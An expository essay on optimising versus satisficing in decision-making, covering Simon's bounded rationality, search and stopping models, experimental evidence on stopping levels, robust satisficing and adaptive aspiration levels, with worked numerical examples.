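# Optimising and satisficing in adaptive systems whose standards are hard to state in advance

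## What optimising and satisficing each require

Optimising means choosing an option that is at least as good as every other available option, according to a stated ordering. Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a standard of "good enough", usually the first one found. A couple looking for a flat would optimise by viewing every flat in town and taking the one they rank highest, and satisfice by taking the first one with two bedrooms and a rent they can afford.

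Traditional economics assumed an optimiser, an "economic man" who knows his options, has stable preferences and can work out which option ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing him with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. Economists now call this approach bounded rationality, though the phrase dates from 1957 (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024, *Simon's bounded rationality*). The ideas also apply outside economics, to any adaptive system, meaning any animal, firm or machine that detects changes in its environment or requirements and alters its behaviour in response.

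*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), describes how he first encountered the problem in 1934–5, while studying Milwaukee's public recreation facilities. The school board and the city's public works department ran the facilities together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the programme's aims, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between physical maintenance and play supervision. Simon's economics books suggested comparing what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. The administrators couldn't do this because nobody had measured how spending affected results, and the two did not even have the same results in mind. One thought of a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, the other as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

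### The elements of a choice

Simon began his 1955 paper with the parts that models of rational choice share. He listed six, of which a given model may need only some:

- the options available, a set A;
- the options considered, a set Å that lies inside A and may be much smaller;
- the possible outcomes, or results, a set S;
- a pay-off V(s), the value that the chooser places on each outcome s;
- for each option a, the set Sₐ of outcomes that may follow from it;
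- the probability Pₐ(s) that outcome s will follow from option a.

In Milwaukee, A would have contained every possible division of the recreation money, and Å only the divisions that somebody had put forward.

Optimising needs most of this list. If each option has one known outcome, the chooser takes the option with the highest V. If outcomes are uncertain but the chooser knows the probabilities, the chooser takes the option for which the sum of Pₐ(s) × V(s) is largest. A cautious chooser who does not know the probabilities can use the max-min rule, taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. All three rules require a pay-off for every outcome of every option and a single scale that ranks those pay-offs. The chooser must also be able to specify the outcomes exactly, which, as Simon observed, leaves no room for unanticipated consequences.

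Simon knew of no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. This was an argument from the absence of evidence, and he admitted that his own alternatives rested on "casual empiricism". By his Nobel lecture, he could cite field studies of how firms made decisions, though he still called the subject "grossly undercultivated".

His main simplification was to let V take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A chooser with this kind of pay-off has a goal, a condition that a result either meets or does not meet. An evaluation function contains much more information because it gives every possible result a value, so the chooser can compare any two. Setting an aspiration level turns an evaluation function into a goal by fixing the value that separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory results, such as the lowest price a house seller will accept.

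Given a goal, a satisficer picks a set S′ of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all fall inside S′. It can stop searching once it finds one. It needs detailed knowledge only of the options that look likely to lead into S′, so it can leave most of the links between options and outcomes vague.

Simon compared this with linear programming, a planning method that expresses limits as linear inequalities. A mobilisation plan is feasible if it stays within the country's work force and steel-making capacity. A feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan has a higher pay-off. A planner who wants only a pay-off above some figure can add that requirement as another inequality and test for feasibility, without checking whether a better plan exists.

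| Element | Optimising | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Options available | All of them, or a proof that covers them all | Only those met before the search stops |
| Options considered | Must include a best available option | May be few, and can grow during the search |
| Outcomes | Every possible outcome of every option | Every possible outcome of the option under test |
| Pay-offs | An ordering that compares each option with the rest | A line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory |
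| Information linking options to outcomes | Certain outcomes, probabilities or worst cases, for all options | Assurance that one option leads only to satisfactory outcomes |

A chooser can test whether an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, and options found later do not change the answer. To show that an option is best, the chooser must compare it with every other option or find an argument that covers them all, and one overlooked option can make the claim false. Sometimes such an argument is easy to find. A chess player who sees a forced mate need not look for another, because no result in chess is better than a win. But this works only where the chooser knows in advance how good a result can be, and officials dividing a city's recreation money do not.

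Satisficing, as the 1955 paper defines it, is still demanding in that every possible outcome of the chosen option must be satisfactory. A single conceivable disaster therefore rules an option out, however improbable it is. An unforeseen consequence can also make the test give the wrong result, just as it can with a calculation of the best option. The advantage of satisficing is that it requires foresight about only one option at a time.

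Other formal accounts assume more than this. *Characterization of the Satisfactory Decision Principle* (Takahara, Nakano and Kijima, 1978) ranks all the options in a single order, then divides the ranking into a satisfactory and an unsatisfactory part. An optimiser takes the top option, while a satisficer takes any option in the satisfactory part. This account is clear, but for some choices nobody can produce such a ranking.

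### Best options and maximal options

An ordering is complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A chooser may instead be unable to compare them, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever pays ten dollars more, but someone who cannot compare a sociable job in a cold city with a lonely one by the sea will probably still be unable to compare them if one pays ten dollars more.

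Leaving options uncompared need not be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the decisiveness that completeness imposes as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", and mathematicians and economists have worked out theories of rational preference without completeness since the 1960s. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) also argued against a common scale by citing a large body of evidence that people's choices are not consistent and transitive, where transitivity means that someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the experiments commonly mix preferences that people held at different moments, and a person who changes her mind has not contradicted herself. The case against assuming a common scale is therefore safer if it rests on options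 that people cannot compare.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997) distinguishes two meanings of "best" that differ when some options are incomparable. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if the chooser prefers no other available option to it. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option that is incomparable with some alternative is not optimal. If preferences do not run in a circle, a finite set of options always has at least one maximal option, but it may have no optimal one.

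Sen cared about the act of choice partly because of what he called decisional inescapability, meaning that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. Milwaukee had to spend its playground money somehow, even if its two administrators never agreed on what a playground was for. In that position, someone who insists on an optimal option has nothing to choose, but someone who accepts a maximal one can act and truthfully say that no available option was preferable. Maximal choice requires less knowledge of values than optimal choice does, but the chooser must still survey all the options.

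### Two criteria with no common measure

People judge results by criteria such as cost, safety and comfort. Simon replaced the single pay-off with a list, or vector, of pay-offs (V₁, V₂, …), one for each criterion. His example was a person who compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. The vector can also represent a group decision, with one pay-off for each member, or an uncertain choice, with one pay-off for each way events could turn out. Economists usually combined the entries into a single scale, using indifference curves for one person's criteria and probabilities as weights for uncertain choices. Simon kept the entries separate and gave each its own aspiration level, k₁, k₂ and so on. A result is satisfactory if every Vᵢ is at least kᵢ.

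Suppose an official has three spending plans for a playground and marks each out of ten, first for upkeep and then for supervised play:

- plan A: (8, 3)
- plan B: (5, 6)
- plan C: (4, 5)

B beats C on both criteria, so anyone who has seen all three plans can rule out C. A beats B on upkeep but loses to it on play, and the official cannot say how much upkeep is worth how much play, so neither plan is preferable to the other. C is not preferable to either of them, so A and B are both maximal and no plan is best.

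An official trying to optimise could add the marks together, which gives 11 for A, 11 for B and 9 for C. If upkeep counts double, the totals are 19, 16 and 13, and A wins. If play counts double, they are 14, 17 and 14, and B wins. C loses to B under any positive weights. The choice between A and B therefore depends on the weights, which the official doesn't have, and any procedure for picking one of them as best relies on assumed weights.

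Aspiration levels need no weights. With levels of (5, 5), the official rejects A, which has only 3 for play, and C, which has only 4 for upkeep, and takes B. This result depends on the levels chosen, since levels of (6, 3) would have selected A. Someone who sets a separate minimum for each criterion does not have to state a rate of exchange, but still has to decide how much of each is enough.

### No satisfactory option, or several

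Simon admitted that his procedure has two gaps, since there may be no satisfactory option or more than one. The playground plans show both. If the official sets levels of (7, 5), A fails on play and B and C fail on upkeep, so no plan passes. If the levels are (4, 3), all three pass.

When several options pass, the simplest extra rule is to take the first satisfactory one. This gives a definite answer when the options arrive in a fixed order. Otherwise the answer depends on the order of search, for which he had no theory. Satisficing by this rule can also end on an option that is not even maximal. An official with levels of (4, 3) who looks at C first will adopt C and stop, although B would have been better for both upkeep and play.

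How serious this is depends on what the aspiration levels mean. If the official's goal is only to reach 4 and 3, C achieves it as fully as B does. If higher marks are still worth having, the official has lost something, and whether the loss was reasonable depends on how much more effort it would have taken to find B.

One remedy for both gaps is to raise the aspiration levels when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are hard to find. Raising the levels from (4, 3) to (5, 5) reduces three acceptable plans to one. No plan meets (7, 5), but B passes if the official lowers the upkeep level to 5, and A passes if the official lowers the play level to 3. In Simon's later account, aspirations "along one or more dimensions" drift down until some option meets them, but the account does not settle which dimension should move. To decide which standard to relax, the official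 still has to make the comparison between upkeep and play that they could not make at the outset.

The other remedy is to keep the standard and widen the search, moving options from A into the considered set Å. Suppose the official asks for another plan and the planners produce plan D, at (7, 5). D meets the required levels, which none of the first three plans did. It is worse than plan A for upkeep and worse than plan B for play, so there are now three maximal plans and still no best one. The official can therefore satisfice by choosing D, but still cannot optimise.

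People do seem to search in this way. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option would bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he allowed and tried to invent others that depended less on chance. He offered this only as "crude empiricism", and an informal trial on acquaintances deserves no more weight than that. He expected people to differ in how much they rely on each remedy, and described those who mostly widen the search and keep their standard as more persistent.

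Neither remedy shows that the standard was right. A chooser who lowers the levels far enough will always be satisfied, even if the result is poor, and a wider search may find nothing because no option meets the standard. Simon thought that a minimum pay-off could replace optimisation in practice if someone could set it "reasonably", so his claim depends heavily on what counts as reasonable.

### Time, combinations and unstated criteria

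This describes a single choice in which the options, the pay-offs and the standard stay fixed. Simon claimed a fairly complete model only for that static case. He saw that one choice changes the chooser's position for the next, and that experience can change the pay-offs, since an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". An adaptive system meets both effects constantly. It often has to replan, which means replacing or repairing a plan while carrying it out because circumstances, knowledge or aims have changed. An option that was best, or good enough, when the plan began may be neither by the time the system acts on it.

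The playground official also had only three plans to compare. Most plans combine smaller decisions, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with each decision added. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions already give 1,048,576 plans, and Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. Nobody inspects that many options one by one. In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that a chooser can instead find the optimum of a simplified model or a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one, and he held that neither approach is better in general. The word "available" therefore needs care when options are combinations, because an option may exist in principle but be beyond any search the chooser can carry out.

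The remaining difficulty is that weights, aspiration levels and goals all presuppose that somebody can write down what makes a result good. Simon noticed that organisations often replace an abstract aim with a tangible one whose achievement they can observe and measure. The tangible aim is a proxy, which stands in for a criterion that nobody can fully state or measure. The official's marks for upkeep and play may both be proxies, and the list of criteria may be missing a third. If plan B sends heavy traffic down a street where children walk to school, it still passes at (5, 5). Plan C, which B beat on both marks, may then be the plan that the city should have chosen.

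## Whether satisficing is a form of optimising

One reply to Simon is that satisficing is optimising that takes into account the time and money spent on search. Because looking at options uses both, a chooser who stops at one that is good enough may end up better off overall than one who keeps looking. On this view, the official who adopts the first acceptable playground plan is solving a larger problem, which includes the time and money it would take to get another plan. If that is right, every aspiration level is the answer to an optimising problem, and there is no need for a separate theory of satisficing.

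### Paying for each look

The American economist George Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, considered a buyer who has to ask sellers for their prices. If half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3, a buyer who asks one seller expects to pay $2.50. Asking a second lowers the expected minimum price to $2.25, a third saves another 12.5 cents, and a fourth about 6 cents. The savings shrink, but each visit costs about as much as the last. Stigler's rule is to search until the cost of one more visit equals its expected saving. If a visit costs 10 cents, someone buying a single item should ask three sellers.

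The savings shrink quickly in real markets too. In February 1959, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same Chevrolet, with a standard deviation of $42. If such prices follow a normal distribution, Stigler's figures imply that a buyer who visits five dealers pays about $49 less than the average price, and one who visits ten pays about $65 less. The second five visits save only about $16 in total. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Stigler forte* quotes him as estimating that visiting 15 more dealers after the first five would save perhaps $5 or $10.

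Stigler's buyer decides before searching how many sellers to ask. Lippman (2016), in *Search and the development of the economics of information*, calls this a fixed sample search and describes it as the first explicit model of how people acquire information. This kind of search wastes some effort, since a buyer who finds a $2 seller on the first visit has no reason to make a second. A buyer who decides after each visit whether to make another can do better, and the best way to decide closely resembles satisficing.

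### The best acceptance price

Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time. Each offer costs c to obtain and is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The seller can stop at any time and take the best offer so far, and wants to maximise the average value of the accepted offer minus the total cost. This is an optimal stopping problem.

Let r be the value of an offer that would leave the seller indifferent between stopping and paying for one more. The next offer beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it beats r by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to the cost gives

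c = (1 − r)²/2, so r = 1 − √(2c).

On average, the seller gains by paying for another offer when the current one is below r and loses when it is above r. The best policy is therefore to accept the first offer of at least r, which economists call the reservation price. This price stays the same throughout the search because earlier offers carry no information about later ones.

If c is 0.02, r is 0.8. One offer in five reaches 0.8, so the search takes five offers on average and costs 0.1. The accepted offer averages 0.9, which leaves an expected net gain of 0.8. A seller who followed Stigler's plan and fixed the number of offers in advance would do best with six. The highest of six offers averages 0.857, which leaves 0.737 after costs.

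An optimiser in this situation behaves exactly as a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 would. Someone watching could not tell whether the seller had calculated 0.8 or guessed it. But a satisficer may have some other level. A seller who accepts the first offer of at least t expects a net gain of (1 + t)/2 − c/(1 − t), which gives these results when c is 0.02:

| Acceptance level | Expected number of offers | Average accepted offer | Expected net gain |
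|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

All five sellers satisfice but only one optimises, so the two ideas differ even in the case that best suits the claim. The difference might not matter to someone in practice, because any level from 0.6 to 0.9 in the table comes within 0.05 of the best result, so a seller with a rough idea of the right standard loses little. Setting the standard much too high is worse here than setting it too low, because the seller keeps paying for offers and almost never accepts one.

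### Options of different kinds

The seller's offers all come from the same source. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) considers how to search when the sources differ. Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each with its own distribution of rewards, opening fee and delay before she learns the contents. She opens as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps only the best reward.

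Weitzman gave each box a reservation price z, the sure reward at which Pandora would be indifferent between taking z and opening the box with z as her fallback. If there is no delay, z is the value at which the opening fee equals the expected amount by which the reward exceeds z. For a uniform reward between 0 and 1, this gives z = 1 − √(2c) again. Pandora should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

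The resulting order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop one or both of two technologies, but will use only one. The interest rate is 10 per cent a period.

- Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise.

The company should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer, and has a higher average reward. Developed alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7, but starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. Omega also has the higher reservation price, at about 58 against just under 56. If omega succeeds, the company can stop and save the cost of alpha, and if it fails, the company can still develop alpha. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, a 2023 survey, explains a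 similar example by the information that the first box gives about what to do next. A box's place in the order does not depend on how bad its low rewards are, because the only reason to open it early is the chance of ending the search.

This adds a theory of the order in which to examine options, which Simon lacked. It is also further from ordinary satisficing, because Pandora has a separate threshold for each box and her stopping level falls as she works through the best prospects. Someone who opened the boxes in arbitrary order and applied one fixed standard to all of them would usually do worse.

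Weitzman also warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". For example, if the company had money to develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. If opening one box reveals something about the others, the best order may be very complicated. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that letting Pandora take a box without looking inside, as a job seeker might accept a post without visiting the office, can change both the order of search and when she should stop.

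### What the house seller would have to know

Simon considered optimal thresholds in the appendix to his 1955 paper, six years before Stigler did. He was answering the objection that a seller who calls both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory prices for a house would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one after another, so the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. The seller therefore sets an acceptance price each day and sells to the highest bidder above it. Simon asked how a rational seller would choose that price.

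The best acceptance price for any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and setting the best acceptance prices afterwards. If the house must be sold by a certain date, the seller can work out these prices backwards from that date. Suppose a seller has three days and receives one offer a day at no cost, with offers spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the last day the seller accepts anything and expects 0.5, so the acceptance price for the second day is 0.5. Half the offers on the second day exceed 0.5, and these average 0.75. Otherwise the seller waits and expects 0.5. The acceptance price for the first day is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625.

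Once the seller has these prices, they only have to compare each offer with the price for that day. But Simon pointed out that computing the prices requires "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of offers on every later day. Few people selling a house have that, even if the market doesn't change while they sell. He thought that a seller without it would start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until an offer was acceptable, "without ever making probability calculations". Such a seller has an aspiration level and a way of adjusting it, but didn't find that level by solving an optimisation problem.

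He gave a more general version of the answer in the body of the paper. If results and search costs had a common measure, such as money, one could speak of an optimal amount of persistence and call one searcher more rational than another. But he held that choosers generally don't know the cost of finding another option and have no weights for combining different criteria. Stigler conceded part of this, accepting that a buyer who enters a wholly new market has no idea how widely prices vary, and so no idea how much search is rational. He left that problem "for others to explore".

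A defender of the claim can reply that the seller can optimise under ignorance too. The seller could begin with beliefs about the market, revise them after each offer, and compute the best policy given those beliefs. This is possible in principle, but the resulting policy may no longer resemble satisficing. Suppose a dull market produces offers of 50 every time, a lively one produces offers of 60 or 100 with equal probability, and each further offer costs 5. A seller who is offered 50 learns that the market is dull and should accept, while one who is offered 60 learns that it is lively and should wait for 100, which will take two more offers on average. No aspiration level can produce this policy, because it accepts 50 and refuses 60.

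In *Satisficing*, the economist Roy Radner observed that the theory of optimal search began with a few simple problems in which the best policy uses an aspiration level. In other fairly simple and plausible problems, the best policy has no aspiration level, even one that may change with everything observed so far. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) qualifies this somewhat by proving that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. Still, people use aspiration levels far outside the cases in which anyone has proved them optimal. Radner thought that economists should start from this behaviour and work out its consequences, instead of solving for the optimum in ever more complicated problems.

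Radner modelled a manager who oversees several activities and can work on only one at a time. Each activity fluctuates randomly, but tends to improve when the manager works on it and decline otherwise. The manager always attends to whichever activity is doing worst, a habit Radner called "putting out fires". Suppose there are two activities, and each gains 3 points a week with attention and loses 1 without it. In the long run the manager divides the time evenly, and both grow by 1 point a week. The manager survives if no activity ever falls to zero. Radner's main result is that if any way of allocating effort gives the manager some chance of survival, putting out fires does too. It need not give the best chance, and the result depends on his assumptions about how activities rise and fall. But he could show that the habit works without assuming that the manager had computed anything.

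### Deciding how long to deliberate

Thinking also takes effort, which causes trouble for decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. According to the standard theory, someone offered a bet on a remote digit of π should compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that trying to allow for the effort of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

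David Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Working out the sum takes effort, so the person must also decide how to work it out, for example by a detailed forecast or a rule of thumb. Choosing between those methods takes effort too, so the person must decide how to choose a method, and so on without end. If satisficing is rational only because someone has weighed the effort of deliberating and found the best place to stop, that person needs to have settled every problem in the series.

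The economist John Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, described this regress by writing P for the original problem and F(P) for the same problem with the cost of solving P added. Solving F(P) has a cost too, which only F(F(P)) includes. Conlisk still wanted economists to treat thought as a scarce resource. They can do so and stop after a step or two, but their model then leaves out the cost of the last calculation, as the traditional theory left out the cost of the first. Radner accepted this. In his view, a manager may try to improve how they search for improvements, but at some level it stops being useful to assume that the search is optimal.

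Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, instead continued the regress beyond every finite level. He showed that this produces a model of everything the chooser perceives as an option, including every way of refining those perceptions. The chooser must pick the option that seems best, because any doubt about it would already appear as a further option. Economists can therefore assume without contradiction that a chooser of limited rationality optimises.

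Lipman's result preserves the claim that satisficing is a form of optimising, but weakens it, because the chooser optimises perceived value and the option that seems best may be a poor one. Thorstad objects that the problems at higher levels of reflection look less and less like any that a limited person faces, because each is harder to solve than the one before and solving them soon brings little benefit. A model with infinitely many levels of reflection doesn't help a person who can't decide between two pension plans.

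Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. Saving a given sum is rational if no other sum would have been better, and a method of deciding is rational if no other method would have been better, counting the time and effort it takes. Neither judgement depends on an answer at the next level up, and people may face only the first few levels because they can't deliberate any higher. This removes the regress from the theory of what makes a choice rational, but it doesn't tell people how to find the best method, and Thorstad doesn't claim that satisficing does either. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed to end the regress by satisficing at some level. Thorstad replies that a satisficer must still pick an aspiration level, an order of search and a way of adjusting the level, and can deliberate about all of them.

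### How students stop searching

If people's aspiration levels are optimal thresholds, they should change when, and only when, the optimal threshold changes. Testing this requires more than a record of what people chose. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, any set of choices is consistent with satisficing if the order of search can vary, because an observer can always suppose that every option was good enough and that the person took the first one they found.

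Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided this problem by recording how people changed their minds. They showed students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money. Each sum was written in words as either three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took effort. The values averaged about $4, high ones were rare, and the students had seen a graph of the distribution. The students could change their selection as often as they liked before submitting a final choice.

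In the main version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the most valuable option almost 38 per cent of the time and lost an average of $3.12 a round, or 17 per cent of the highest available amount. From their switches, Caplin and colleagues estimated the value at which they typically stopped searching:

| Options in the list | Missed the best, three operations | Stopping level, three operations | Missed the best, seven operations | Stopping level, seven operations |
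|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | $10.05 | 24% | $8.41 |
| 20 | 22% | $11.73 | 56% | $8.39 |
| 40 | 29% | $16.38 | 65% | $10.39 |

A second version, with 76 students and 1,066 lists, paid students for whichever option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. They learned which moment only afterwards, so they had a reason to keep their current favourite selected. For 68 of the 76, switches went from lower to higher values much more consistently than random switching would. A fixed stopping level correctly described about 86 per cent of decisions to stop or continue in lists of simple sums and about 78 per cent in lists of complicated ones, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A fixed time limit fitted badly because students who found a good option early stopped early.

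Caplin and colleagues also considered whether the students had looked at every option but miscalculated. They simulated students who made errors of the size needed to explain the choices. With 40 complicated options, the simulated students missed the best one 44 per cent of the time, and the real students 81 per cent. Most of the students therefore stopped early, at something like an aspiration level.

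Whether that level was optimal is less clear. It was generally lower for the complicated sums, as it should be if they took more effort to work out. But the optimal level depends only on the effort of examining an option and the distribution of values, and both were the same for a list of 10 simple sums and a list of 40. The students' level rose from about $10 for the short list to about $16 for the long one. Under the formula that Caplin and colleagues give for the optimum, the students were optimisers who cared only about money and effort only if avoiding the work of one simple sum was worth about 32 cents to them in the short list and about 6 cents in the long one.

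The version that paid students for their selection at a random moment offers another test. A new selection becomes less likely to count as the two minutes pass, so an optimiser's stopping level should fall. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that it did. A falling level conflicted with 32 per cent of the comparisons they could make, and a fixed level with 24 per cent. Stopping levels were lower in this version than in the untimed one for four of the six kinds of list, which agrees with the theory only weakly. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have brought a rule of thumb into the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, a long list often means an unfamiliar market, where looking at more options helps a person learn what a good one is. The experiment was small and its subjects were all students at one university, but its results only partly fit the optimising account.

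### Guarding against a wrong model

In *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2006), the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim used satisficing to protect against error in the chooser's model of the world, rather than to save effort. He defended this approach as a standard of rational choice in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2011), written with the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the physician Clifford Dacso. They called it robust satisficing and meant it for situations in which nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on what may happen.

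A robust satisficer first decides what result is good enough, then asks how wrong the model could be before each option failed to deliver it. An option's robustness is the largest error at which it still delivers that result. Let h be the size of the error, so h = 0 means the model is exactly right. Suppose the worst result is 10 − 4h for one option and 8 − h for another. Someone who trusted the model completely would take the first and expect 10.

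If the chooser requires a result of at least 7, the first option meets this requirement for h up to 0.75, since 10 − 4 × 0.75 = 7. The second meets it for h up to 1, so the robust satisficer takes the second. With a requirement of 7.6, the first option tolerates an error of 0.6 and the second only 0.4, so the robust satisficer takes the first. The preference reverses where (10 − q)/4 = 8 − q, at a requirement q of about 7.33. Below that point, the chooser gives up a higher predicted result to tolerate a larger error.

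The obvious objection to robust satisficing is that it is still optimising, because the satisficer compares all the options and chooses the most robust one. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich added that the method is a form of the max-min rule, or maximin, and that engineers already knew its measure of robustness as the radius of stability. *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change* shows the similarity in a table that lists the satisficing measures beside maximin and the radius of stability. The table separates "local" satisficing, which works outwards from a best estimate until an option fails, from "global" satisficing, which measures the share of all scenarios in which an option meets its requirement. The local measure can mislead if the best estimate is far from the truth, because an option can tolerate every small error around the estimate and still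 fail in practice.

Ben-Haim replies to the charge that robust satisficing is maximin by arguing that the two methods require different knowledge. To apply maximin directly to the results, a chooser must say how large the error could be. If h could reach 1, the worst results are 6 and 7, so maximin selects the second option. If it could reach only 0.5, they are 8 and 7.5, so maximin selects the first. A robust satisficer must state a requirement but not a limit on the error. For example, a doctor may know what outcome a patient needs without knowing how wrong the prognosis could be.

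This reply shows that the methods differ in use, but it does not refute Sniedovich's formal point, since a mathematician can write robust satisficing as a maximin problem by changing what counts as the pay-off. The charge of optimising is also correct in a limited sense, because the chooser maximises the margin for error, although the result only has to be good enough. Robust satisficing therefore cannot save effort as Simon's procedure does, by stopping at the first acceptable option. A chooser could recover some of that saving by also setting a required margin, say 0.7, and taking the first option that reaches 7 with that much room for error. Both options in the example would pass.

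### A procedure and a standard

Much of the disagreement comes from using "satisficing" for both a procedure and a standard of rationality. The procedure is the way of searching and stopping that Simon described. Under the standard, a choice is rational if its result is good enough, even when the chooser knows of a better option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a similar distinction with arithmetic, where the axioms determine which sums are correct, but nobody would use them to teach children to add.

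Thorstad's example of satisficing is a traveller who will book the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. The traveller rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Thorstad thinks that choosing this room was irrational, because the other was better, but that deciding by satisficing may still have been rational, because a more careful method would have taken more effort than it was worth. The economist Frank Knight made the same point in 1921 when he advised that it is sometimes rational to be irrational, which is not a contradiction if the choice and the method of choosing are judged separately.

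Satisficing as a standard is harder to defend. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined a home-seller who could get a higher price with no extra delay, effort or risk, but who declines because the lower one is satisfactory. Search costs can't explain this choice. Thorstad suspects that the seller seems reasonable only because readers add costs back into the example, such as a slower sale or greedy relatives. Even a seller with no use for the extra money could accept it and give it away.

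David Schmidtz defended satisficing in *Rational Choice and Moral Agency* (1995) as a strategy for people with many goals. Someone who settles for a good enough job can stop looking for work and give the time to their children. Michael Byron objected in *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998) that this defence relies on optimising. He argued that if settling is rational because it serves the person's goals as a whole better than further search would, the standard is still to do what is best, and satisficing is a means of meeting it.

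Byron's argument works where one option is best overall. The parent who gives up a better job for more time at home may be unable to compare the two lives, just as the official could not compare plans A and B. In that case, the parent has not failed to meet any standard that optimising sets. Slote's seller can compare the two prices, because they are in the same currency, and has been offered the higher one.

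## Setting a standard when the environment changes

The seller whose offers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, at a cost of 0.02 each, did best with an acceptance price of 0.8. Suppose the market weakens during the search and offers now range evenly from 0 to 0.7. No offer will reach 0.8, so a seller who holds out for that price never stops searching and loses 2 for every hundred offers. At the same cost per offer, the best acceptance price in the weaker market is about 0.53. On average, a seller using that price sees about four offers before selling and nets about 0.53.

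A fixed threshold also fails when the market improves. If offers come to range from 0 to 2, a seller who still accepts anything from 0.8 up nets about 1.37 on average, while one who holds out for at least 1.72 nets about 1.72. Asking too little is harder to notice than asking too much, because the seller sells quickly instead of seeing one offer after another fall short.

### Moving the aspiration level

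Simon called his rule for raising and lowering aspiration levels "a vague principle". He left open how to measure the difficulty of finding satisfactory options, though he thought the cost of getting better information might be a suitable measure. He also expected people to raise and lower their levels at different speeds.

A simple way to make the principle exact is to move the level part of the way towards each new result:

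a(t+1) = a(t) + α(x(t) − a(t)).

Here a(t) is the aspiration level in period t, x(t) is the result in that period, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the level moves. Suppose the seller in the weaker market starts at 0.8, sets α to 0.2 and counts each offer as a result:

| Offer | Level when the offer arrives | Decision | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Refuse | 0.76 |
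| 0.10 | 0.76 | Refuse | 0.63 |
| 0.45 | 0.63 | Refuse | 0.59 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | Accept | 0.60 |

The seller escapes the endless search without working out that the market has changed, but the rule doesn't find the best acceptance price. The rule follows typical offers, so over a long run the level settles around their average, 0.35. The best price depends on the chance of an unusually good offer and the cost of waiting for one. The loss is small here, since a seller with a level of 0.35 still nets about 0.49.

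A larger α makes the level adjust faster but also makes it less stable. If α is 0.2, the level covers half the distance to a new average in about three periods, but random variation in the offers keeps it moving by about 0.07 either way even when the market is steady. If α is 0.05, it moves by only about 0.03 but takes about 14 periods to cover half the distance. A seller couldn't choose well between them without knowing how often the market changes.

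The rule is riskier when x(t) is the chooser's own result, because a bad habit can then lower the standard used to judge it. If someone uses a method that yields 0.3 when another would yield 0.6, their level will sink towards 0.3 and they will soon regard the method as good enough. Attouch and Soubeyran (2009), in *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, analysed a related process in which an agent sets a new satisficing goal at each step and knows only the options near its present position. The agent moves if the extra benefit, over the time it expects to enjoy it, exceeds some fraction of the sacrifice that moving requires. They proved that the agent can settle permanently into a routine worse than any local maximum (an option better than all its neighbours).

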